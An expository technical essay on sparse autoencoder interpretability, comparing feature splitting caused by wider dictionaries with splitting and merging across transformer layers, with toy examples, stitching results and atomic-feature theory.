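# Feature splitting and merging across transformer layers compared with splitting caused by wider dictionaries

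## Sparse dictionaries, layers and the two kinds of splitting

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers in this field often describe a language model's internal state with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Feature splitting occurs when a broad entry in one dictionary, such as one that responds to all punctuation, corresponds to several narrower entries in another. The two dictionaries may differ in size, or they may describe the same model at different depths. Comparing across depths is harder because the model itself changes the state between them.

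### The residual stream

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and keeps one vector of numbers for each. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes little more than which token it is, and then passes through a stack of layers: 12 in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 26 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads it and adds its own output, so that

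$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \text{attn}_\ell + \text{mlp}_\ell$$

where $x_\ell$ is the state on entering layer $\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is just the embedding plus everything that the blocks so far have added. What one block has written stays there unless a later block deletes it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do exactly that. Whatever differs between the states before and after a layer therefore comes from two additions, one by attention and one by the MLP.

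A feature is a property of the input that the model itself represents, such as "this word has its legal sense". The usual working assumption is that a feature is a direction in the residual stream: when the property is present, the vector has a component along a fixed direction, and a longer component means a stronger presence. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote the assumption as

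$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ its strength on this input, and $b$ a constant. Only a few of the $f_i$ differ from zero on any one token. That sparsity lets a model hold many more features than its vector has numbers (768 in GPT-2 small), at the price of some interference between them. Bricken and colleagues applied the sum to the neurons inside an MLP; *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same form to the residual stream. Whether models are really composed of such features, or whether the sum is only a convenient description, is a question on which Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic.

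### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the directions in advance, and the individual numbers in the residual stream are no guide to them: one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave as before. An SAE learns a set of directions from data. In the form that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used for Google's Gemma 2 models, it has an encoder and a decoder,

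$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score, and the function $\sigma$ sets scores below a learned threshold to zero. The decoder adds up the remaining entries, weighted by their scores. The loss is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, plus $\lambda$ for each non-zero entry of $f(x)$. Other designs enforce sparsity differently. Bricken and colleagues penalised the sum of the activations, and TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest ones.

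A latent is one learned unit of the dictionary. It has an activation, $f_i(x)$, and a decoder direction, the column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that the SAE adds to the reconstruction in proportion to that activation. The width of the dictionary is its number of latents, and L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses eight SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. As width increased, the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14, while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. The wider dictionaries therefore use hardly any more latents per token, but they select them from a larger set.

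Early papers used "feature" for both the dictionary unit and the thing in the model that the unit was supposed to capture. Lieberum and colleagues adopted "latent" for the unit to keep the two apart, and Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* A latent may match one feature of the model, combine several, or cover only part of one, so a split among latents does not by itself imply that anything in the model has split.

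Suppose a model's state has only four numbers. A comma puts it at (4, 3, 0, 0), a full stop at (4, 0, 3, 0) and a question mark at (4, 0, 0, 3). The leading 4 represents punctuation in general, and the position of the 3 distinguishes the marks. Suppose also that the three marks are equally common and that an SAE has only one latent for punctuation. The best decoder direction for that latent points at the average of the three states, (4, 1, 1, 1), which at unit length is about (0.92, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23). The latent fires at 4.36 on every mark and reconstructs (4, 1, 1, 1), so the squared error on a comma is 0 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

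The SAE now has three latents for punctuation, with directions (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6), and its encoder uses the same directions. On a comma, the comma latent scores 5 and the other two score 3.2, which a threshold of 4 sets to zero. The reconstruction is 5 × (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) = (4, 3, 0, 0), which is exact. L0 on punctuation is 1 in both dictionaries, but with $\lambda = 1$ the loss drops from 7 to 1.

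### One dictionary per layer

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. Lieberum and colleagues released residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and for layer 12 they added several other widths, up to about 524,000 latents. Researchers can therefore compare widths at a fixed layer or layers at a fixed width. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes a similar collection for every layer of the Gemma 3 models.

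Because the training runs are separate, latent 500 at layer 4 has no built-in link to latent 500 or any other latent at layer 5. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) traced a latent for panic and anxiety through GPT-2 small by correlating activations between neighbouring layers. Its index is 21891 at layer 0, 19235 at layer 1 and 20272 at layer 2, and it changes again at each of the next three layers, although each pair of latents in neighbouring layers has a correlation of at least 0.96.

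Even at a single layer, the model alone does not determine the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares two SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. By the paper's criterion, they shared 42% of their latents.

So researchers have to work out any correspondence between layers afterwards. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) looks for the reordering of one layer's latents that brings their weights closest to those of another layer's latents. A reordering gives each latent exactly one partner, which works for the panic latent but can't match a broad latent to three narrower successors.

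A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on several layers at once. Each latent has a single activation, which the encoder computes from the states at all those layers, and a separate decoder direction for each layer. One latent can therefore represent a feature at every layer where it appears, even if the feature's direction changes between layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* and found that most directions change substantially across layers. However, latents may span fewer layers than this design suggests. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) blanked out one layer at a time in crosscoders that covered eight layers, and found that the average latent depended on only about two of them.

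### Splitting by width, splitting by depth, and merging

A broad latent might fire on all punctuation, while three narrower ones fire separately on commas, full stops and question marks. The broad latent is the parent, and the narrower ones are its children, which divide up the inputs it fires on. The splitting is width-wise if the parent belongs to a narrow SAE and the children to a wider SAE at the same layer. It is depth-wise if the parent belongs to the SAE at layer 4 and the children to the SAE at a later layer, usually layer 5. In depth-wise merging, layer 4 has separate latents for the three marks, and layer 5 has one punctuation latent that corresponds to all of them.

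Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" for the splitting caused by wider dictionaries. Their narrowest dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and the next wider one had three. All the dictionaries described the same activations in a single-layer transformer, so the increase could not have come from a change in the model.

Suvorikova and colleagues describe an idealised version of such a split, in which each of the parent's inputs belongs to exactly one child. Child $i$ has the parent's activation $z$ on its own inputs and zero elsewhere. If it accounts for a fraction $p_i$ of the parent's total squared activation, the cosine similarity between its activation pattern and the parent's is $\sqrt{p_i}$. With three children that each account for a third, each similarity is about 0.58. Real dictionaries are less tidy, and Leask and colleagues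 found latents in wider SAEs that resemble several latents of a narrower one. A parent also sometimes remains alongside its children but doesn't activate where a child has taken over its role, which is called absorption.

This arithmetic is the same whether the two dictionaries come from one layer or two. The toy model above can produce the same depth-wise split in two ways. In one version, the state on a comma is (4, 3, 0, 0) at layer 4 and stays the same at layer 5, but the SAE at layer 4 happens to have only one latent for punctuation, while the SAE at layer 5 has three. In the other version, the state at layer 4 is (4, 1, 1, 1) on every punctuation mark, and the marks' states differ only after the next blocks add (0, 2, −1, −1) on commas and the corresponding vectors on full stops and question marks.

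| On a comma | Distinction already present at layer 4 | Distinction computed between the layers |
|---|---|---|
| State at layer 4 | (4, 3, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 1, 1) |
| What the model adds | nothing | (0, 2, −1, −1) |
| State at layer 5 | (4, 3, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 0, 0) |
| Activation of the punctuation latent, layer 4 | 4.36 | 4.36 |
| Activation of the comma latent, layer 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Similarity of the two activation patterns over all marks | 0.58 | 0.58 |
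| Squared error of the layer-4 SAE | 6 | 0 |

The latents have the same directions and fire on the same tokens at the same strengths, so someone who saw only the two dictionaries and their activations could not tell which model they came from. On the SAE side, only the reconstruction error at layer 4 differs, and in a real SAE that error also includes everything else the dictionary has missed.

### What a split between layers could mean

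When a broad latent is replaced by narrower ones at the next layer, the model may have computed a new distinction between the two layers, which is refinement. Alternatively, the distinction may already have been present at the earlier layer, but only the later dictionary has separate latents for it. In that case the dictionaries do differ, but the split is the same kind that a wider dictionary causes, even if the two SAEs have the same nominal width. Merging is ambiguous in the same way, since a general latent at layer 5 may result from the model's computation or may just be a coarser dictionary entry.

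When a feature splits between layers, the model may have computed a new distinction, or the dictionaries may differ. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) reports that features in early layers tend to be low-level, such as words that start with certain letters, and that later ones tend to be more abstract, so the model does compute new things across layers. But if two SAEs at one layer can disagree about more than half of their latents because of their starting weights alone, then finding finer latents at layer 5 than at layer 4 is weak evidence that the model did anything. The kind of distinction matters too. A real model can already tell a comma from a full stop at the embedding, so a punctuation latent that splits at layer 5 very probably does so because of the dictionary. Whether "charge" is a legal or an electrical word depends on the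 surrounding text, which an attention block has to bring in, so a split between those senses may reflect the model's computation.

Balcells and colleagues found latents in GPT-2 small that are general in an early layer and have more specialised counterparts in later layers. Their evidence is mainly correlational, and they write that they have no theory of how the specialisation occurs. Lieberum and colleagues listed matching latents across layers and the splitting of latents with width as two separate open problems. That separation is fair, but anyone who tries to match latents across layers also has to deal with splitting caused by width.

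The answer changes how one should read a diagram of the model's computation. Suppose an arrow runs from "punctuation" at layer 4 to "question mark" at layer 5. If the model refined the feature, the arrow represents a real step, and one can look for the attention heads or neurons that carried it out. That search will fail if the later dictionary is merely finer, because no such step happened. In that case, a monitor for question marks could also have worked at layer 4. Separate dictionaries for each layer clutter such diagrams even without splitting. In a hypothetical case from Lindsey and colleagues, three features that persist over several layers become 13 latents, and most of the arrows between them mean only that a feature is still present.

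A split between layers can come partly from the model and partly from the dictionaries. A distinction may be present at layer 4 but too faint to get its own latent under the sparsity penalty, and the next layer may amplify it enough to get one. The model has then done something between the layers, though less than one would infer from the dictionaries.

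## How features divide when a dictionary is made wider

Widening the dictionary at one layer replaces some broad latents with narrower ones and also adds latents for things the narrow dictionary missed. Researchers have measured both changes, but they disagree about whether widening eventually produces a fixed set of units.

### The first examples

Bricken and colleagues saw the base64 latent in their 512-latent dictionary split into three in the 4,096-latent dictionary and into many more in the 16,384-latent one. One of the three latents fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The researchers found no obvious pattern in the third until they decoded the strings it responded to and saw that they contained ordinary ASCII text.

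In a one-layer model, one can read off which next tokens a latent makes more likely, and the children differed in sensible ways. The latent for digits promoted further digits much less than the latent for letters did, probably because the tokeniser would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The narrowest dictionary also had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which promoted words like "denominator" and "theorem". The widest dictionary had latents for "the" in more specific fields. The one for machine-learning text promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and the one for gravitation and field theory promoted "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". This suggests that the model was already making these distinctions and the narrow dictionary had averaged over them.

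Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a narrow dictionary covers the same features less specifically. They also noticed that latents could both split and merge from one dictionary to the next, so the links between their dictionaries did not form a tree.

The best-known example is from 2024, when researchers at Anthropic trained much larger SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE with 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, the SAE with 4 million had two, and the SAE with 34 million had eleven, according to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026). The larger SAEs also had latents for individual chemical elements that the smaller ones did not represent. This is a different effect from splitting, because those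 latents had no parent to split from.

Both studies used models that are now long out of date. They established that splitting happens, but one can't tell from their hand-picked cases how much of a wider dictionary consists of split latents and how much is new.

### Inserting latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, introduced a counting method that Leask and colleagues later extended. The paper used the eight SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each twice as wide as the one before. All eight were trained on 300 million tokens of web text with the same sparsity penalty.

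| Latents | L0 | Reconstruction error | Drop from previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.33 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.26 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.17 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.12 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.07 |

Each doubling helps less than the last. L0 stops rising at about 6,144 latents, although the width then grows another sixteenfold.

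Stitching compares two of these SAEs at a time. For every latent in the SAE with 1,536, Bussmann and Leask found the closest decoder direction in the SAE with 768, measured by cosine similarity. They then inserted the latent into the narrow SAE with its own encoder weights and its own direction, so that the reconstruction became

$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x}_{\text{narrow}} + f_i(x)\, d_i$$

and checked whether the average error went up or down. If the narrow SAE had missed what the latent represents, the error should fall. If it already covered the same information, the sum now counts that information twice. In the toy model of punctuation, the state on a comma is (4, 3, 0, 0), and an SAE with a single punctuation latent reconstructs it as (4, 1, 1, 1), with an error of 6. Inserting the comma latent adds another (4, 3, 0, 0). The total is (8, 4, 1, 1), and the error rises to 19, even though the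 comma latent is the more accurate of the two.

The results for GPT-2 small followed this pattern, and a new latent's similarity to the closest old latent predicted fairly well which case it fell into.

| Similarity to the closest latent in the narrow SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (657 latents) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (879 latents) | 281 | 598 |

Bussmann and Leask called the latents in the upper row novel and those in the lower row reconstruction latents, meaning that they restate what the narrow SAE already had. By this count, 43% of the wider SAE's latents are novel, although the summary of their post gives about 35%. Almost all the latents that the threshold marks as novel reduce the error, but so do about a third of the reconstruction latents. If they had sorted the latents by their effect on the error instead, 909 of them, or 59%, would have counted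 as novel.

So the share of novel latents depends on the definition, and Bussmann and Leask describe the choice of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary. The threshold also doesn't carry over between models. Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for two SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents. Still, ordinary differences between training runs don't fully explain the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal width, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold.

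One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure", for which the narrow SAE had no latent to split. The most similar latent in the narrow SAE, with a similarity of only 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". On tokens where the "make sure" latent is active, the narrow SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the wider SAE.

Latents that repeat old information have to replace their counterparts rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked any two latents, one from each SAE, whose similarity exceeded the threshold. They then swapped each linked group as a whole, removing the parents and inserting the children. In the toy model, this replaces the punctuation latent with the three latents for individual marks and reduces the error on a comma from 6 to 0. In GPT-2 small, most swaps raised the error slightly when made alone, and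 nearly all lowered L0. By inserting the novel latents and then making the swaps, they could move smoothly from one SAE to the next, up to a width of 12,288.

Inserting all 657 novel latents together cut the narrow SAE's error by almost 10%. Moving to the wider SAE cuts it by 18%, so close to half of the improvement must come from the latents that replaced old ones. This is consistent with the table, where 281 latents resemble an old latent but still reduce the error, because a child can point in nearly the same direction as its parent and still carry information that the parent lacks.

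The days of the week are a fairly simple example of splitting. In the discussion under their post, Bussmann and Leask described a single weekday latent in the SAE with 768 latents and a separate latent for each day in the SAE with 49,152. The direction of the weekday latent is close to the mean of the seven day latents' directions, just as the toy punctuation latent points in the average direction of its marks. But the wider SAE also had latents that fire on several days, so the split was not simply from one latent into seven.

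### Latents that combine other latents

Some latents in a wide SAE resemble several latents in a narrow one, which is hard to explain if widening only divides latents. Leask and colleagues illustrate a possible explanation with coloured shapes. A narrow dictionary with three latents for colours and three for shapes can describe any of the nine combinations, with two latents active each time. A wider dictionary can have a latent for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one has to be active. These latents are more specific, but they add no information about colours or shapes.

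To find out whether real latents are combinations of this sort, they trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE rewrote each of the 49,152 directions from one of the GPT-2 dictionaries as a sum of about four meta-latents from a set of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein was a combination of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words that start with a capital E. As a check, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active on a given latent and asked it to pick that latent from five candidates. GPT-4o-mini was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

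The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, so a narrow dictionary can describe a wide one to a fair extent, but not fully. The meta-SAE explains 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from German scientists in general.

### Five latents for coffee

Stitching relies on directions and reconstruction errors, whereas much of the informal evidence for splitting relies on descriptions of latents. Someone finds several latents on one topic, reads the labels a language model wrote for them, and concludes that a broad feature has divided into the narrower ones the labels describe.

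Ronge and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. In an SAE at layer 18 with about 32,000 latents, five have labels that mention coffee. The labels cover drinks, particularly wine and coffee; coffee and related terms; coffee-related experiences; cafés and coffee culture; and the cultural significance of coffee. For each label, they chose ten words or phrases that should fit it better than the other labels, such as "Pinot Noir" for the first and "WiFi" for the café latent. They recorded how strongly each of the five latents fired on all fifty and rescaled the results to make the latents comparable.

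If the labels were right, each of the five latents should have been the strongest on its own ten terms, but only the general coffee and café latents were. On the terms for cultural significance, the general coffee latent scored 4.16 and the cultural-significance latent 1.09. The wine-and-coffee latent barely responded to any of the lists because, as a further test showed, it fires on what follows "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison".

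Ronge and colleagues take the broad overlap as a sign that the five latents belong to one cluster produced by splitting. This may be true, but they had no narrower SAE in which to look for the parent. The test also doesn't show that the latents are interchangeable, because the "cup of" latent plainly does something distinct that the labels describe badly. The safer conclusion is that descriptions alone are not enough to establish how many children a split has or what separates them.

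### Features recovered in order of prevalence

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a stable set of units underlies the features SAEs find at different widths, and that wider SAEs recover more of these units. The experiments on GPT-2 small had instead given the impression that each width divides the same activations differently.

Their theory starts from an exact version of the usual working assumption that a model's vector is a sparse sum of feature directions. There are $M$ atomic features, or atoms, each with a fixed direction $a_i$ and a non-negative strength $z_i(x)$. The vector for an input $x$ is the sum of the terms $z_i(x)\, a_i$, with at most $K$ atoms active at once. They prove that any dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries that still describes every input exactly must use at least $2K$ entries on some inputs. The proof requires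 some conditions, chiefly that different sparse combinations lead to clearly different vectors and that the atoms vary freely.

A real SAE has far fewer latents than there are atoms and reconstructs its inputs only roughly. The recovery principle, the paper's main theorem, covers that case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and rank the atoms from the most prevalent to the least. For an SAE with $m$ latents, let

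$$T(m) = \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_{(j)}$$

be the total prevalence of all atoms beyond the first $m$. If the SAE uses $K$ active latents and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, then it recovers every atom with

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary widens, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms pass the bar, while those that passed it before stay recovered.

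The theorem guarantees relatively few atoms. Suppose the prevalence $p_{(i)}$ of the atom with rank $i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the atoms that pass are those with a rank up to some multiple of $\sqrt{m}$. Making the dictionary four times as wide only doubles the number of guaranteed atoms. In simulations, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover a much larger fraction than the theorem guarantees.

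The theorem gives a testable prediction that many latents in a narrow SAE should reappear in every wider one, though none of this proves that language models contain atoms. Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which search systems use to compare texts. They trained TopK SAEs on the vectors of about 90 million texts, at every power of two from 512 to 131,072 latents. They matched each SAE's latents one-to-one with those of each wider SAE separately, and counted a latent as persistent if it had a partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every wider SAE.

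In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents persisted in the Google model and 69.4% in the Nvidia model, meaning they had a partner at all five larger widths. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. By comparison, 87.0% of the latents in the Google model's 4,096-latent SAE had a partner in a second SAE of the same width, trained from different random starting weights. Making the dictionary up to 32 times wider therefore loses only moderately more latents than retraining it at the same width.

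These SAEs differ in sparsity as well as width. Peng and colleagues raised $k$, the number of latents that a TopK SAE keeps active, from 32 in the narrow SAEs to 128 in the two widest. With $k$ also set to 128 in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, persistence fell to 58.7% and 63.6%. That is still a majority, but the "about 70%" figure comes from a series in which $k$ increases with width.

Wider dictionaries are also less reproducible. At 32,768 latents, only 54.5% had a match in a run with different starting weights. This is consistent with the theory, which does not guarantee recovery of the rarest atoms in any dictionary. The data support this explanation, at least in the wider SAEs, where a randomly chosen persistent latent is more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one in 80 to 92% of cases.

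### Parents that vanish and return

Splitting looks like a counterexample to all this, because a parent that gives way to its children has not persisted. The recovery principle in its basic form doesn't cover parents and children, since it requires that either of two atoms can be active without the other. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a separate version for families in which the parent is active whenever a child is. This version promises less. A wide enough SAE will have latents that fire on the right inputs for the parent and for each child, but their directions may differ from those of the atoms, because for any $\lambda \ge 0$

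$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\, a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

Both sides use two latents, which fire on the same inputs and add up to the same vector, so SAE training favors neither side.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that parents and children can coexist in one dictionary. Its SAEs, trained on embeddings of about 420,000 scientific abstracts, contained families in which the parent fires along with each child, while the children rarely fire together. The new prediction is that a parent lost at some middle width should come back at a larger one.

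Peng and colleagues found such cases with the first letters of words, a test other researchers have applied to Gemma 2 2B. At each dictionary width, they took the latent that best identified words beginning with "a" and measured how often it fired on words with particular second letters. The results for Gemma 2 2B were as follows.

| Latents | $k$ | "ab" words | "ah" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
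|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, no latent covers the whole family any more. Separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" now cover most of the words with those prefixes. At 131,072 latents, the dictionary has latents for the individual prefixes and also one for "a".

The proposed explanation is that splitting depends on how many latents the SAE has available for a family of related atoms. Suppose a family has a "pet" atom, a "dog" atom and a "cat" atom. If the SAE has room for one latent, that latent points mostly along "pet", with a little of "dog" and "cat" mixed in, and fires on all pets. With room for two, the best choice is one latent for "pet plus dog" and one for "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on pets in general. With room for three, each atom can have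 its own latent. Peng and colleagues call the mixed latents molecules. The decoder directions support this explanation, since the middle-width SAE's latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" all contain a sizeable share of the "a" direction. But the researchers used latents of the widest SAE as stand-ins for the atoms, so this evidence assumes that the widest SAE has found them.

An SAE is limited both in how many latents it has and in how many can be active at once. To describe a dog with separate latents for "pet" and "dog", it must have both active, and a tight limit discourages that. When Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs 128 active latents too, the dip at middle widths disappeared. They conclude that splitting may be mainly the result of too strict a sparsity limit. If so, the wider dictionary was at most part of the reason the "a" latent returned.

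In the same experiments, the researchers also counted 114,762 parent–child pairs in the widest SAE for the Google model, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Across first letters, cities and biological species, the SAEs on average identified both broad and narrow categories best at one of the two largest widths, whereas a dictionary that had become finer throughout would have lost the broad ones.

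### Whether any width is the right one

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members do not break down into smaller ones. They conclude that SAEs do not find such a set at any width. Narrow SAEs are incomplete, because wider ones have novel latents, and wide SAEs are not atomic, because meta-SAEs can decompose their latents. They leave open whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing a width to suit the task.

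It is not disputed that if atoms exist and SAEs recover them in order of prevalence, every narrow SAE is incomplete and every wider one will have novel latents, as stitching found. The disagreement is over the composite latents. Leask and colleagues found them in wide SAEs and infer that more width leads to more combinations. Peng and colleagues see the composites as molecules that break up once the SAE has enough latents and can use enough of them at a time. They explain the San Francisco cluster in the same way, arguing that its latents point in similar directions because each still contains the atom for the region.

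The GPT-2 series can't settle the question because L0 stayed near 43 while the width grew from 6,144 to 98,304, and the atomic theory also predicts composites under those conditions. The embedding experiments raised $k$ along with the width and found fewer signs of composites. The median similarity between the directions of latents for two-letter prefixes beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. But an embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, while a residual stream has a vector for each token at each layer, and Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. A direct test would be to train a series of wider dictionaries at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with L0 growing alongside width, and then train a meta-SAE on the widest dictionary.

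For now, the atomic view better explains why so many latents remain when a dictionary is widened. But the sceptical view is a better guide to any particular SAE. Even if atoms exist, nobody knows how many there are or how many are active at a time, so nobody can tell which latents in a given dictionary are atoms.

This makes it risky to compare two layers even when their SAEs have the same width and L0. One layer may have more features to represent with the same number of latents, or more features active on each token, so the two SAEs can be at different stages of the sequence that the "a" latent went through. A parent that is present at layer 4 and missing at layer 5 could be in the middle of its dip, even if the model didn't change the feature between those layers.

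## Why training for sparsity divides features

An SAE's loss includes only reconstruction error and sparsity, not how the model's later layers use the state. If removing the latent for a general feature lowers the loss, the dictionary can therefore lose that feature even though the model treats it as a single feature.

### The saving from dropping a parent

Suppose a general feature is present on 10% of tokens, and each of those tokens also has exactly one of several specific features. A dictionary with latents for the general feature and for each specific one uses two latents on each of these tokens, or an average of 0.2 per token over all text. A dictionary with only the specific latents uses an average of 0.1. If the two reconstruct the state equally well, the second has the lower loss. It also needs one fewer latent, so it can use that latent to represent another feature.

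The reconstructions can be equally good because each specific latent's direction can include the general direction as a component. In the toy model of punctuation, the state on a comma is (4, 3, 0, 0). One dictionary could describe it exactly with a punctuation latent along (1, 0, 0, 0), active at 4, and a comma latent along (0, 1, 0, 0), active at 3. Another could describe it exactly with a single comma latent along (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0), active at 5. In the second dictionary, the latents for commas, full stops and question marks all point partly along the general direction, but no single latent fires on all three marks. An attention head in the next layer might still read only the first number of the state and respond to all three alike.

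All the usual sparsity rules favour the second description. Counting active latents gives 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Adding up the activations, as an L1 penalty does, gives 4 + 3 = 7 for the first and 5 for the second, because two sides of a right-angled triangle are together longer than the third. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but if it uses only one latent for the comma, it can use another for something else. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, for a pair of latents at equal reconstruction quality, both L1 and TopK favour folding the general direction into the specific latent.

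With TopK, using fewer latents helps only when the limit on active latents is tight. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that the latent for "a" words survived at middle widths once more latents could be active. By contrast, a penalty on every active latent applies regardless of the dictionary's capacity.

### Latents for combinations

The same saving can add a latent where no parent and child are involved. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, consider two features, A and B, each either present or absent, with directions $v_A$ and $v_B$. Two latents are enough to describe every case, since the state with both features is just $v_A + v_B$. The average number of active latents is then

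$$L_0 = p_A + p_B$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two features. Alternatively, the SAE can have three latents that never fire together: one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for "A and B" along $v_A + v_B$. The reconstruction is the same, but now

$$L_0 = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that both are present. This is lower whenever A and B ever occur together, so a sparsity penalty always favours the third latent, even if A and B have nothing to do with each other.

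Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging dictionaries by description length instead, meaning the number of bits needed to report which latents are active and how strongly. For latents that are simply on or off, a latent with firing probability $p$ takes an average of

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per token, and the total is the sum over latents. If A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, the two criteria give the following results.

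| A and B occur together on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens (chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When the features are independent, the extra latent lowers L0 but lengthens the description. When they nearly always occur together, it reduces both L0 and description length. With these frequencies, the three-latent version gives the shorter description once the features occur together on about 2.5% of tokens.

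Ayonrinde and colleagues also tested the description-length criterion on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. The sparsest and widest SAE had latents that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while the SAE with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that recur in several digits. Description length is a better guide than L0 to which latents are worth having, but it still describes the statistics of the data, so it can't show whether the model has a separate feature for "A and B".

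### A two-valued attribute in many pieces

Researchers need independent evidence about a model to say that an SAE has divided something the model treats as one. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had such evidence for a task in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is the name that occurs only once. One attribute the model uses is that name's position in the opening clause, which has only two values, first and second.

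Makelov and colleagues first built a dictionary by hand. For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall mean. To change the position attribute, they removed one of its two vectors and added the other. On more than 80% of prompts, the model then produced the same next word as when they replaced the activations outright. Representing each value with one vector therefore closely matches how the model uses the attribute.

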